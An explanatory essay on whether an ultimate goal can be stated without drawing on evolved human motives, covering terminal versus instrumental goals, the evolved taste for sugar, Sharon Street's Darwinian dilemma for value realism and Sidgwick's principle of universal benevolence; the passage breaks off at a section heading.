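# Can an ultimate goal be stated without drawing on evolved human motives?

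## What the question asks

An ultimate goal, also called a terminal or final goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. People want good food, the company of friends and freedom from pain, and most of them could not name a further purpose that these things serve. Evolutionary theory can often explain such wants as products of natural selection, which favoured them because ancestors who had them tended to leave more offspring. Some writers think all human values arose this way. Whether anyone can state an ultimate goal that owes nothing to this history is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what claims about good and bad mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

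### Means and ends

A nurse gets up at five to go to work because she needs the wage. She needs the wage to buy food, and she wants food because hunger is unpleasant. If a friend asks why she minds an unpleasant feeling, she will probably have no further reason to give. Working, earning and buying food are instrumental goals, and she would drop each one if it stopped leading to the next. Being rid of hunger is a terminal goal because the chain of reasons ends there.

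The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, followed two chains of this kind. In one, a man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. In the other, he wants health so that he can work, he works for money, and he wants money because it buys pleasure. Hume argued that such chains must end in something "desirable on its own account", because otherwise the reasons would go on for ever. He added that people desire this final thing because it agrees with human sentiment, and that reason has no part in choosing it.

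The chains support the claim that reasons eventually stop. They don't show that reasons always stop at a human sentiment, which Hume argues for separately. A philosopher who thinks that reason sets some ends by itself can accept everything Hume says about the man and his exercise. The chains also don't show that a person has only one ultimate end, or that everyone has the same ones.

A little mathematics makes the distinction sharper. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes an idealised decision-maker who has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a probability function P that gives the chance of each outcome for each action. The decision-maker picks the action A with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes O:

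EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Suppose a decision-maker's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of giving penicillin is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it, so the decision-maker gives it. The sister's survival appears in the utility function and is a terminal goal. Penicillin does not appear there, so the wish to give it comes entirely from the probabilities. If the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the wish would disappear, but the utilities would not change.

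This gives a rough way to tell the two kinds of goal apart, by changing what an agent believes about causes and effects, keeping everything else the same, and seeing which wants go away. The test is rough because human minds are less tidy than the formula. The same essay concedes that people have no full record of where their values came from and have to reconstruct it, with plenty of room for error. In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek go further and say it is unknown whether humans have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

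Philosophers also speak of intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* characterises as the value that something has "in itself" or "for its own sake". These phrases can refer to different kinds of value. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) distinguishes intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has if it is valuable as an end. A widower may treasure his wife's ring for its own sake because she wore it, which is a fact about the ring's history rather than its internal properties. Terminal goals correspond to final value in this sense, except that calling something a terminal goal only describes what an agent pursues and leaves open whether it is worth pursuing.

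### The taste for sugar

An evolved heuristic is a disposition to want, feel or judge that natural selection favoured because it tended to help ancestors reproduce. A common example is the liking for sweet things, whose biology is fairly well understood. Primates taste sugar through the T1R2/T1R3 receptor. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis reveals novel insight into the molecular determinants of function*, describe sweet taste as crucial to primates' survival and fitness because it influences what they eat.

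The liking for sugar also seems to be old. *Is sugar as sweet to the palate as seeds are appetizing*, a 2023 study of white-faced sakis (South American monkeys), compared their preferences among five sugars at equal molar concentrations. The sakis preferred sucrose to fructose and fructose to glucose, with maltose and lactose at or near the bottom. *Taste responsiveness of Western chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus) to five food-associated saccharides* found that chimpanzees rank the five sugars in almost the same order. Squirrel monkeys, spider monkeys and ruffed lemurs do too, and humans report much the same order of sweetness. Pigtail macaques are an exception, so primate ancestry does not fix the ranking for every species. Still, upbringing or culture could not easily explain this much agreement between people and lemurs.

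*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay in the Sequences that draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, explains the liking for sugar as the result of a long run of small successes. Calories were scarce, and individuals who liked sugar ate more of the food that supplied them and went on to reproduce. After many generations, the whole population carried the gene for this liking. This history left the body with a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes the animal want more food like the food it has just eaten, and nothing in that circuitry represents offspring.

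Selection favoured reproduction, but the eater wants sweetness. The two went together well enough in the ancestral environment, but they no longer do. Diet soda is perhaps the clearest case, since it satisfies the want without supplying the calories that once made the want useful. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, mentions it alongside contraceptives, which let people act on a desire for sex while preventing the reproduction that explains the desire. Yudkowsky and Grognor, in *Adaptation Executors*, point out that people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients don't begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as they would if taste buds aimed at fitness.

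The test from the penicillin case suggests that the eater wants sugar itself, rather than wanting to reproduce and having out-of-date information about sugar. A want that rests on a mistaken belief should fade once the person corrects the belief, but a diabetic who knows exactly what sugar does to her still finds it sweet and still wants it. She may refuse cake because she also wants to stay healthy, but learning about reproductive biology would not make it taste worse to her.

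A thought experiment in *humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes the same point about enjoying beautiful scenery. A visitor offers to replace your enjoyment with mechanical reasoning that would be better at what the enjoyment used to do, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The author would refuse. That is one person's answer, but it's hard to imagine many people accepting, and anyone who refuses wants the scenery for something other than its contribution to fitness.

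An evolved heuristic, such as the liking for sweetness, can be an ultimate goal even though it arose because it served reproduction. Whether a want is instrumental depends on its place in a person's reasons, not on its history. Natural selection has no purposes, so the liking was never a means to anything that an agent was trying to achieve. According to JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, dispositions that once contributed to genetic fitness have become human terminal values, while fitness itself is not among the goals humans have.

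The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the term "vicarious selectors" for mechanisms like taste that stand in for natural selection. An animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter has rejected the berry before selection could eliminate the animal. Such mechanisms make mistakes, as when a toxic fruit tastes sweet. Heylighen also applies the term to people's intuitive sense of beauty, safety and fairness, which he thinks is rooted in old instincts. That claim is far more ambitious than the one about taste and needs its own evidence.

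Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its design and its past. The trait must have spread partly because it gave its bearers an advantage over those with some alternative. The liking for sugar is therefore still an adaptation in a city where it makes people ill. And if people who share a certain ideal happen to have more children today, that alone does not make the ideal an evolved heuristic.

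"Primate heuristics" is an informal term, not coined by any particular author, for the evolved heuristics of human beings. Tegmark uses a similar phrase when he describes human emotional preferences as "heuristic hacks" that worked fairly well in the habitat where people evolved. The term is slightly misleading about when the heuristics evolved, because bacteria were swimming towards food and away from poison long before there were primates, and some human dispositions may have appeared only after the human line split from that of the other apes. It is still a useful reminder that the heuristics belong to a particular kind of animal, and that an agent with another history might have quite different ones.

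### Four kinds of independence

Asking for a goal "without reference to evolved heuristics" can mean at least four things. The division below is this report's own.

Under one meaning of the question, a goal is independent in content if someone can state it without mentioning human feelings, preferences or judgements. "Make this iron bar as hot as possible" meets this condition, but "make everyone happy" doesn't because it mentions a feeling.

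A goal can also be independent in origin, meaning that people did not come to hold it through evolved dispositions. This is hard to test, because a person may reach a goal by argument but have listened to the argument out of evolved curiosity. Evolved dispositions influence nearly everything people do, so the interesting cases are those where a disposition explains why people settled on this goal rather than another.

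A goal is independent in justification if the case for it does not rest on intuitions that evolution explains. This is different from independence in origin, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a boy learns the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers because he wants to impress his teacher. His wish to impress people very likely has an evolutionary explanation, but that does not weaken the proof. It is much less clear whether the case for an ultimate goal can ever be independent of its holder's motives in the same way.

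Finally, a goal is independent in motivation if it could motivate an agent without evolved drives such as hunger, fear or fondness for others. Hume would have expected such an agent not to act on the goal merely because it understood it, since he held that reason, "being cool and disengaged, is no motive to action".

A goal can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The goal "maximise the number of paperclips", familiar from a thought experiment about an artificial agent, mentions no human feeling. People invented paperclips for their own purposes, but the goal could be restated in terms of bent wire of a certain size. Its content is therefore independent of human motives, or nearly so, but there is no case for pursuing it. Lacking a case doesn't make it pass the test of justification by default, because there has to be a case for a goal before anyone can ask what that case depends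 on.

Many people defend the goal "relieve suffering", and it needs little explanation. But its content draws on evolved motives, because suffering is a feeling that animals evolved to avoid. Heylighen describes pain as a signal of potential bodily harm, and creatures that ignored the signal would have tended to die young. That explains why each animal avoids its own pain, but not why a person should care about the pain of someone on another continent, or whether suffering is bad. A defender of the goal can say that anyone who has been in agony has learned what is wrong with it, and that this would be just as true if pain had come about in some other way. A critic can answer that selection would have made us find agony bad whether or not that reaction was correct. They disagree about justification, so rewording the goal would not resolve the dispute.

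Read literally, the question is easy to answer, because anyone can state an ultimate goal that mentions no human motive, as the paperclip case shows. It is harder to find a goal that passes the test of content and is also worth having. Tegmark ran into this problem when he looked for a final goal for the universe and found none that appeared both "definable and desirable". But his result depends on what he counts as desirable. He objects that the physical goals he considered give no assurance that humanity would survive, and the wish for humanity to survive is plausibly an evolved motive itself. Someone who also wanted the goal's justification to be independent of evolved motives would have to defend that objection on other grounds before using it.

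Philosophers and scientists have proposed several goals that might not draw on evolved human motives. One is impartial concern for everyone, which means giving one individual's good no more weight than another's equal good. This leaves open what an individual's good is, so some writers try to define well-being as pleasure, satisfied desires or something else. Another goal is to find out how things are, and one version of it is a quantity, the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty, measured in bits. Some philosophers argue that reason requires certain goals of any agent able to reflect on what to do. Other goals refer only to physical or mathematical quantities, such as the entropy of the universe or the amount of computation it can carry out.

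## The argument that all human values are evolved heuristics

Anyone who proposes one of these goals as an exception has to answer the argument that all human values come from evolved drives. According to this argument, natural selection gave people drives that influence what they learn to pursue, and people later reflect on those pursuits and turn some of them into principles. On this view, even the loftiest ideals trace back to natural selection, as the taste for sugar does.

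### From drives to principles

Returning favours, for example, is an urge, a habit and a moral rule. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the American philosopher Sharon Street (2006) traces the judgement that favours should be returned back to animals that could not make judgements. An animal that helps those who have helped it tends to get more help in future, and so to leave more offspring. Its descendants inherit what Street calls a basic evaluative tendency, a wordless pull to experience one thing as calling for another. A chimpanzee, for instance, seems to feel some pull to help another chimpanzee that has groomed it. Street thinks such pulls were heritable for much of evolutionary history, meaning that genetic differences explained a good part of why some individuals had them and others did not.

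Learning then supplies the particular objects of these evolved motives. The essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. His hunger evolved, but he had to learn that the fridge holds food. A woman may likewise inherit an urge to repay kindness, but she has to learn which neighbour lent her a ladder and what counts as a decent thank-you present where she lives.

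Holding a principle such as "one ought to help those who help you" requires language and the ability to step back from an urge and ask whether to act on it. Street doubts that anyone inherits such a principle, and she thinks people differ over it mostly because of things like culture and upbringing. Selection therefore influences principles indirectly, through the tendencies underneath them, and people can decide on reflection whether to endorse or resist a tendency. She claims that if the tendencies had been very different, the principles would have been too. If people had evolved like lions, males might often feel that the situation demanded killing another male's cubs, and females might not hold it against them. If people had evolved like social insects, they might value their own survival only for its use to the community.

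Her evidence is that people across cultures tend to think that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has deliberately harmed them deserves shunning or punishment. The opposite views are logically possible, but a creature that held them would "run itself off cliffs, seek out its predators, and assail its offspring".

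Selection would produce this pattern, but other causes could produce some of it. Any society whose members have to cooperate would probably teach its children to return favours, whatever their genes. The likeness to chimpanzees helps Street answer this objection, since chimpanzees have no moral teachers, though she admits that claims about what chimpanzees experience need more testing. She also presents her philosophical conclusions as conditional on the evolutionary story being roughly right.

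### Adaptations, by-products and learned values

Street warns against assuming that every human trait is an adaptation. A by-product gave no advantage of its own and spread only because it came along with something that did. The ability to do astrophysics is a by-product, since selection surely did not favour it directly but did favour the abilities it grew out of. People pick up learned values, such as support for a particular football club, from experience or from other people, so someone with the same genes and a different childhood might lack them. The wish to belong to a group may be an adaptation, and a fan's misery when the club loses may be a by-product of that wish.

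*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay from 2022, argues that genes can directly specify very little of a person's values. A person forms the concept of death by learning about the world, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent it. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that detects the thought of death and responds with fear, because the circuit would have no fixed place to connect to. They could, however, wire up a detector for cute faces and link it to reward, because signals from the senses arrive through cells in predictable places, such as the nerve cells of the retina.

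The essay argues that a circuit looking for the concept of a person where it usually forms in the brain cannot explain why people blind from birth care about others. Their brains develop dramatically different functional areas, so the circuit would miss the concept. The author at first gave evolution less than a 4 per cent chance of having found some way round the problem, raised the estimate to about 8 per cent for several interesting mental events after a conversation, and lowered it to 3 per cent after further reading.

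One good objection from readers of the essay is that organisms without brains already seek food and avoid danger, so bodies had machinery for doing so long before anything could form a concept, and genes could connect a newer brain to older signals such as hunger. Another good objection is based on imprinting, in which a young animal becomes attached to a parent. A crude inborn detector only has to pick out roughly the right thing at one early stage, and learning can then take over. Imprinting makes 3 per cent look too low, because it shows that genes and learning can together produce a fairly specific attachment.

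Other comments broadly support the essay. According to one, newer research favours an inborn tendency to notice snake and spider shapes, which makes people more likely to learn to fear them, over the inborn fear that psychologists once proposed. Another quotes a 1960s study of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not see the illusion. Growing up among carpentered corners probably teaches people to see the lines this way. If perception that seems so basic depends on upbringing, values that seem basic may too.

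The genome essay is part of a series by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope on how people acquire values. *The heritability of human values* criticises the series, citing evidence from behaviour genetics that differences in people's values are partly genetic. This evidence shows that genes influence values, but not that they encode any particular one. Mathematical skill, for example, is also heritable, although nobody thinks that doing calculus helped our ancestors reproduce.

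The claim that all human values are evolved heuristics is wrong if it means that selection produced each value separately. A more defensible version is that every value developed, directly or indirectly, from evolved dispositions, with learning and culture supplying much of the content. Street's argument requires only the weaker claim that selection had a large influence on human values taken together.

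### Goetz's claim about terminal values

Phil Goetz, writing on the discussion site LessWrong, drew the bolder conclusion that human values are not terminal values. He held that the human mind tends to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an individual's success in passing on genes through offspring and relatives. He conceded that it does so slowly and unreliably, and that some of its heuristics no longer do so at all. In his view, a system's terminal value is whatever supplies the feedback that shapes it, which for humans is reproductive success. Everything people consciously value would then be a means to reproductive success.

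A commenter in the same thread replied that human values are instrumental only from evolution's point of view, and that evolution has no mind and so no ends that love or friendship could serve. The commenter added that if the deepest process shaping a creature sets its terminal values, there is no reason to stop at reproduction. Evolution itself depends on the tendency of entropy to increase, and few people would call entropy the true goal of human life. Goetz answered that feedback acts on humans at the level of reproduction, and that people reduce entropy locally.

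The commenter is right about ends, whatever one thinks about entropy. Love may have evolved because it served reproduction, but that does not make it a means to reproduction. The same is true of the liking for sugar.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* suggests why even creatures that can plan carry out old adaptations instead of aiming at fitness. He describes how animals found eating, nest-building and helping siblings rewarding before any of them could reason about consequences. When human ancestors began to reason this way, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had, which took a far smaller evolutionary change than reasoning about fitness would have. Selection can't correct these planners case by case either. Tooby and Cosmides, whom Yudkowsky and Grognor quote, observe that selection has no way to "see" one organism in one situation and tailor its behaviour to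 that.

A harsher version of the offer about scenery, also from *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, is a proposal to kill you now and use your atoms to build a being that will spread your genes as effectively as possible. If fitness were your terminal goal, this would be close to the best offer you could get.

Goetz's better argument is that people's supposed terminal values contradict one another, change quickly, and cannot be told apart from biases by any known method. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes an idealised decision-maker that keeps the two kinds of value strictly separate, as some programming languages do with integers and floating-point numbers. Goetz doubts that human brains do this. If he is right, a person's ultimate goals may often be unclear, but it does not follow that her ultimate goal is reproduction.

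### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Goetz's argument concerns what people are after. Street asks whether their judgements about what is good could be true in the way that many philosophers suppose. Her target is evaluative realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes to them. In outline, she argues:

1. Natural selection has had a very large influence, mostly indirect, on what people judge to be good, bad or worth doing.
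2. If realism is true, there are evaluative truths that do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes.
3. Either the influence of selection bears some relation to those truths or it bears none.
4. If it bears none, most human evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, unless people have been extraordinarily lucky.
5. If it bears some relation, realists have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths.
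6. That is a worse scientific explanation of human judgements than one that leaves evaluative truths out.
7. So realism leads either to a far-reaching scepticism about value or to bad science, and people should give it up.

A realist who denies any relation between natural selection and evaluative truth has to treat selection as interference. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. One objection is that people have long reflected on their values, and reflection can correct for selection as a sailor with a compass corrects for the wind. Street replies that people can assess evaluative judgements only by relying on other evaluative judgements. Someone who gives up a prejudice against foreigners because it is unfair relies on a judgement about fairness, which selection has also influenced.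 If all the judgements people start with are unreliable, comparing them may make them consistent, but it won't bring them closer to the truth. This reply depends on selection's influence being pervasive, because reflection could start from even a few judgements that escaped it. Some philosophers think that universal benevolence is one of these.

A realist can say instead that selection helped people to see the truth about value. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured human beings for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street calls this the tracking account. Her alternative, the adaptive link account, is that evaluative judgements spread because they connected circumstances with useful responses. The reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface makes such a connection, as does the mechanism that closes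 a Venus flytrap on an insect. The judgement that we should help those who help us also does this, by presenting the response as called for. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them, and this explanation holds whether or not the judgement was true.

The adaptive link account is simpler, since it does not need evaluative truths. It also explains more clearly why the judgements were useful. An animal that notices a fire or a predator may save its life. But most organisms would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and a truth about value that has no physical effects cannot harm an animal that fails to notice it. The account also covers judgements that many people now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. That judgement makes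 sense if it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks it false cannot plausibly say that people make it because they recognised its truth.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, rejects the three main objections to the tracking account and concludes that realists can resist the dilemma. He claims only that tracking is less implausible than most people have assumed. That may be enough to block the dilemma, but it leaves open whether human ancestors ever grasped an evaluative truth.

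Realists can also say that knowledge of value is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, as knowledge of astrophysics is. Street answers that an ability to detect evaluative truths would have to be highly specialised, and is no more likely to arise by accident than a fully developed eye. This is less convincing if the ability is just general reasoning, which is useful for hunting and planning and might also let people work out what is worth wanting. Street would then ask how anyone could reason to a conclusion about value without starting from an evaluative premise, and philosophers disagree about whether this is possible.

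Street concludes that things do matter, but that their value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value them, which makes her an anti-realist. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. On one version of this view, a woman has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she had one after bringing all her evaluative judgements into line with each other and with the facts, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The overlap between what people value and what selection would have led them to value is then no coincidence, because selection helped to supply the attitudes on which value depends. People can still make mistakes, since a man who looks down on outsiders is wrong if that attitude would not survive his own scrutiny.

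If Street is right, no ultimate goal is justified independently of the attitudes of whoever holds it. An intelligent species descended from lions might then be justified in a goal that humans would find horrifying.

### Third-factor replies

Several philosophers argue that a realist can accept a relation between selection and value without accepting tracking. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set both. A "third-factor" reply looks for something that similarly explains why human judgements and evaluative truths agree.

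David Enoch proposed a reply of this kind in 2010, with survival as the third factor. He assumed that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people's ancestors to approve of what helped them survive, so on this assumption many of their judgements were roughly right, even though nobody had detected an evaluative truth. Erik Wielenberg made a similar argument about rights in the same year. He assumed that any being with certain cognitive abilities has rights. A person needs those abilities to believe that she has rights, so if the assumption holds, anyone who believes she has rights is correct.

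Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the realist's worries, whether or not it is true that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is true, selection has led people to value something that really is good, and a realist can accept this without supposing that selection tracked the truth. If it is false, many human value judgements are wrong anyway, and the sceptical result that Street finds so implausible is correct.

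Critics say that these replies are circular. Selection would have led people to think survival is good whether or not it is, so that judgement is among those in doubt, and a realist can't use it to remove the doubt. Street makes the related objection that realists who identify goodness with some natural property have to rely on their existing judgements to decide which property it is.

Realists can answer that nobody can show a faculty to be reliable without using it at some point. Biologists who explain why eyesight is trustworthy, for example, rely on things they have seen. If a defence of value judgements may not use any value judgements, then by the same standard eyesight cannot be defended either.

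The trouble with this answer is that a third-factor account is too easy to construct. If Street's social insects produced philosophers, those philosophers could argue that the survival of the colony is good, that selection led their ancestors to value it, and that their judgements about value are therefore reliable. Human philosophers could argue in the same way for the view that individuals matter for their own sake. The two arguments are equally well built, but where the species disagree, at most one can be right. A realist who already trusts her values can use a third-factor reply to explain how selection could have left them more or less undistorted, but it won't help her decide whether to trust them or the insects'.

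### Does origin settle worth?

Another objection is that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. For example, a chemist's theory can be correct even if the idea came from a dream.

The origin of a belief can affect whether it is justified, even though it does not settle whether the belief is true. Suppose a woman believes her office is at 20 degrees because the wall thermometer reads 20, and then finds that someone has glued the needle in place. The office may well be at 20 degrees, but without other evidence she no longer has a reason to think so. A belief's origin counts against it when the source would have produced the same belief whether or not it was true, and the believer has no other evidence. A chemist can test a theory in a laboratory, but according to Street, people have no comparable test for their values, because every value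 they might use as a check has the same evolutionary history.

If the evolutionary argument succeeds, realists are not justified in their evaluative judgements unless they can find independent support for them. This does not show that the judgements are false. An evolutionary explanation of kindness, for example, is no evidence that kindness is bad. The argument also applies only to judgements, not to bare wants. Someone who wants sweet food but makes no claim about its value has no belief for the argument to undermine. Anti-realists can keep their justification because, on their view, the truth of a value judgement depends on people's attitudes, however people came by them.

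### Would the argument debunk arithmetic?

Natural selection presumably influenced how people count as well as what they value. If evolutionary explanations undermined arithmetic too, that would be a good reason to suspect a mistake in the argument.

Street answers that, for ordinary facts, we can't explain why it was useful to believe in fires and predators without supposing that they existed. The philosopher Richard Joyce gives the same kind of answer for arithmetic. Suppose two lions go into a thicket and one comes out. Someone who concludes that the thicket is now empty may walk in and die. To explain why the correct sum would have helped her, we have to suppose that one lion was left.

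Justin Clarke-Doane objects that this explanation does not require numbers to exist, since one can simply say that a lion went in, another lion went in, and only one of them came out. The explanation supports counting as a guide to lions but leaves open whether there are truths about numbers that hold independently of human thought. So the evolutionary argument does not threaten ordinary counting, although a realist about numbers may face a difficulty like the one Street raises about value. Value judgements are harder to defend than sums, because the facts about lions give the same information as the sum, whereas no fact about children or food implies that parents *ought* to feed their children.

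Reasons for belief are a harder case for Street than reasons for action. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to her argument, which is that if the dilemma refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Many people who could accept that what they should do depends on their attitudes find it absurd to say the same of what they should believe. Street thinks the dilemma does extend to reasons for belief, though she leaves the question aside in her 2006 paper.

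This is a problem for her own case, which rests on reasons of this kind. She prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, and the preference for simple explanations may well have evolved too. If simplicity counts in favour of a theory only for creatures with certain attitudes, her case against realism holds only for those creatures. She can reply that her readers have those attitudes. She even imagines an alien with entirely different values who reaches her conclusion by the same argument, but she has to assume that the alien shares human standards of evidence.

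## Impartial concern for everyone

Natural selection can explain why people care about themselves, their children and those who return favours. It less easily explains why anyone would think a stranger's good matters as much as their own, since ancestors who acted on that thought would often have helped other people's children at the expense of their own. If any human value escapes Street's argument, impartial concern looks like a good candidate.

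### Sidgwick's principle and its rival

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, gave the best-known statement of impartial concern. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he wrote that each person has a duty "to regard the good of any other individual as much as his own", except when the other person's good is smaller, impartially viewed, or when the agent is less sure of knowing or achieving it. A doctor may therefore treat her brother before a stranger whose illness she doesn't understand, but not merely because he is her brother.

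Sidgwick thought careful reflection would show that this principle, universal benevolence, is self-evident. In a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, a 2014 book on Sidgwick by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, Bart Schultz explains that the principle seems to combine two claims. The first is that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. The second is that "as a rational being I am bound to aim at good generally", not just at part of it. A mother could accept the first claim and reject the second. She might agree that her daughter matters no more than other children, but still see no reason to ignore their relationship when she has one pair of shoes to give away.

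Sidgwick also found it self-evident that a person should not prefer a smaller good now to a larger one later. He connected this with rational egoism, the view that a person's only reason to do anything is to maximise her own good. Schultz points out a gap in this connection, since someone who treats all times alike need not favour herself over other people. Still, Sidgwick thought egoism as credible as benevolence. The two conflict whenever someone can do more good for others only by making her own life worse, and Sidgwick could find no rational way to choose between them. He called this the dualism of practical reason. An afterlife in which virtue was rewarded would remove the conflict, and he spent much of his life on psychical research, hoping to find evidence for a more rational kind of religion.

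### What the symmetry leaves open

The claim that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's has a simple mathematical form. Let V be a function that gives each outcome a value, depending on how well off each individual is. If one individual is at level a and another is at level b, swapping them makes no difference:

V(…, a, …, b, …) = V(…, b, …, a, …)

Economists call this condition anonymity because it makes people's names irrelevant. Repeated swaps can produce any rearrangement, so an outcome's value depends only on how many individuals are at each level.

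Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara face three possible outcomes, with zero standing for a life that is neither good nor bad.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Sum | Lowest level | Total misery (minus the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 | −15 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | −12 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 | −3 | 6 |

Someone who wants the largest sum will choose A, someone who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible will choose B, and someone who wants as much misery as possible will choose C. All three are impartial. If Ann and Cara change places in outcome A, the levels become 1, 5 and 9, but the sum is still 15, the lowest level is still 1 and the total misery is still −15. A friend of Ann's who counts her well-being twice is not impartial in this sense, because he values the original outcome at 2 × 9 + 5 + 1 = 24 and the rearranged one at 2 × 1 + 5 + 9 =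 16.

Impartiality therefore doesn't settle whether a large gain to Ann can make up for a small loss to Cara, or even whether well-being is something to increase. Adding the condition that an outcome is better if everyone in it is better off would rule out the lover of misery, who prefers C to B, but it would not decide between the other two. It also assumes that well-being is worth having, which the symmetry does not include. Sidgwick does speak of aiming at good, which implies a direction, but Kahane (2014) objects in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the principle gives no guidance without a theory of what is good for an individual.

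The symmetry also doesn't settle who counts. A clan that counts each of its members equally and ignores everyone else satisfies the condition for its own members. Sidgwick's followers count every sentient being, meaning any being that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. That extension needs its own defence, and it is also the part of their view that natural selection seems least able to explain.

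### From hive-bees to the unity of reason

In 1871 Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought that unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers" and that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) reports Sidgwick's answer that this might cast doubt on particular rules of common-sense morality, but not on a principle as abstract as maximising everyone's good. A rule about killing brothers makes sense only in something like a hive, but a bee that could reason could ask, as a human can, whether her brother's good counted for less than her own. Sidgwick's answer does not show that she would decide it counted equally.

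Darwin's prediction is open to doubt. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, cites evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants to make the mothers sexually receptive. He treats the evidence with caution, but if it is right, humans may have inherited a similar impulse, yet no society approves of acting on it. Mothers, the infants' fathers and the children would all have evolved reasons to object. This helps defenders of benevolence by making it more plausible that a moral principle could be independent of evolved impulses, but it also makes it harder for them to dismiss rival principles as mere products of selection.

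De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, used Sidgwick's answer to Darwin as an answer to Street, and then used the result to resolve the dualism in favour of impartiality. They set three conditions for an intuition to have the highest degree of reliability:

1. Careful reflection leads to a conviction that it is self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers independently agree.
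3. There is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or of some other process that does not track the truth.

They don't claim that an intuition is false if it fails the third condition, only that it becomes less reliable.

People's feeling that they owe more to their relatives is poor evidence that they do, because natural selection for helping those who share one's genes would give people a strong feeling of obligation to their kin whether or not they had one. When someone asked the biologist J. B. S. Haldane whether he would die to save his brother, he said no, but that he would do it for two brothers or eight cousins. Full siblings share half their genes on average and first cousins share an eighth, so either group would carry as many copies of Haldane's genes as he would lose by dying. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*,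 add that this is only the break-even point, and that a rule of spreading one's genes would require the sacrifice only for three siblings or nine cousins.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that egoism fails in the same way, since people who looked after themselves generally left more descendants. They argue that universal benevolence avoids this problem, because making sacrifices for strangers usually lowers reproductive success, so selection would not have produced the belief that we should do it. They also find similar ideas in the Golden Rule, the instruction to treat others as you would like them to treat you, which appears in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist writings.

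If selection did not favour the belief, something else has to explain why anyone holds it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give a version of the by-product reply to Street, arguing that people reach the belief through a general ability to reason, which also allows them to do advanced physics and mathematics. They add that the parts of this ability are inseparable, so selection could not have removed the moral insight without removing useful kinds of reasoning too.

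This claim about how minds evolved could be wrong. In a passage Schultz quotes from their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that evolution tends to work piecemeal. They mention that mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, so one would expect moral reasoning to be at least as distinct. If an ability to see moral truths evolved separately and made people help strangers to their own disadvantage, selection should have weakened it. They accept that evidence of such separate evolution would undermine their argument.

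Even if the package exists, it raises a different difficulty. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) argues that if belief in benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability to reason, this explains the belief without supposing that people hold it because it is true. By-products of reasoning include mistakes as well as discoveries. The nearest thing to a laboratory test for benevolence is whether other careful thinkers agree with it.

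### The evidence of agreement

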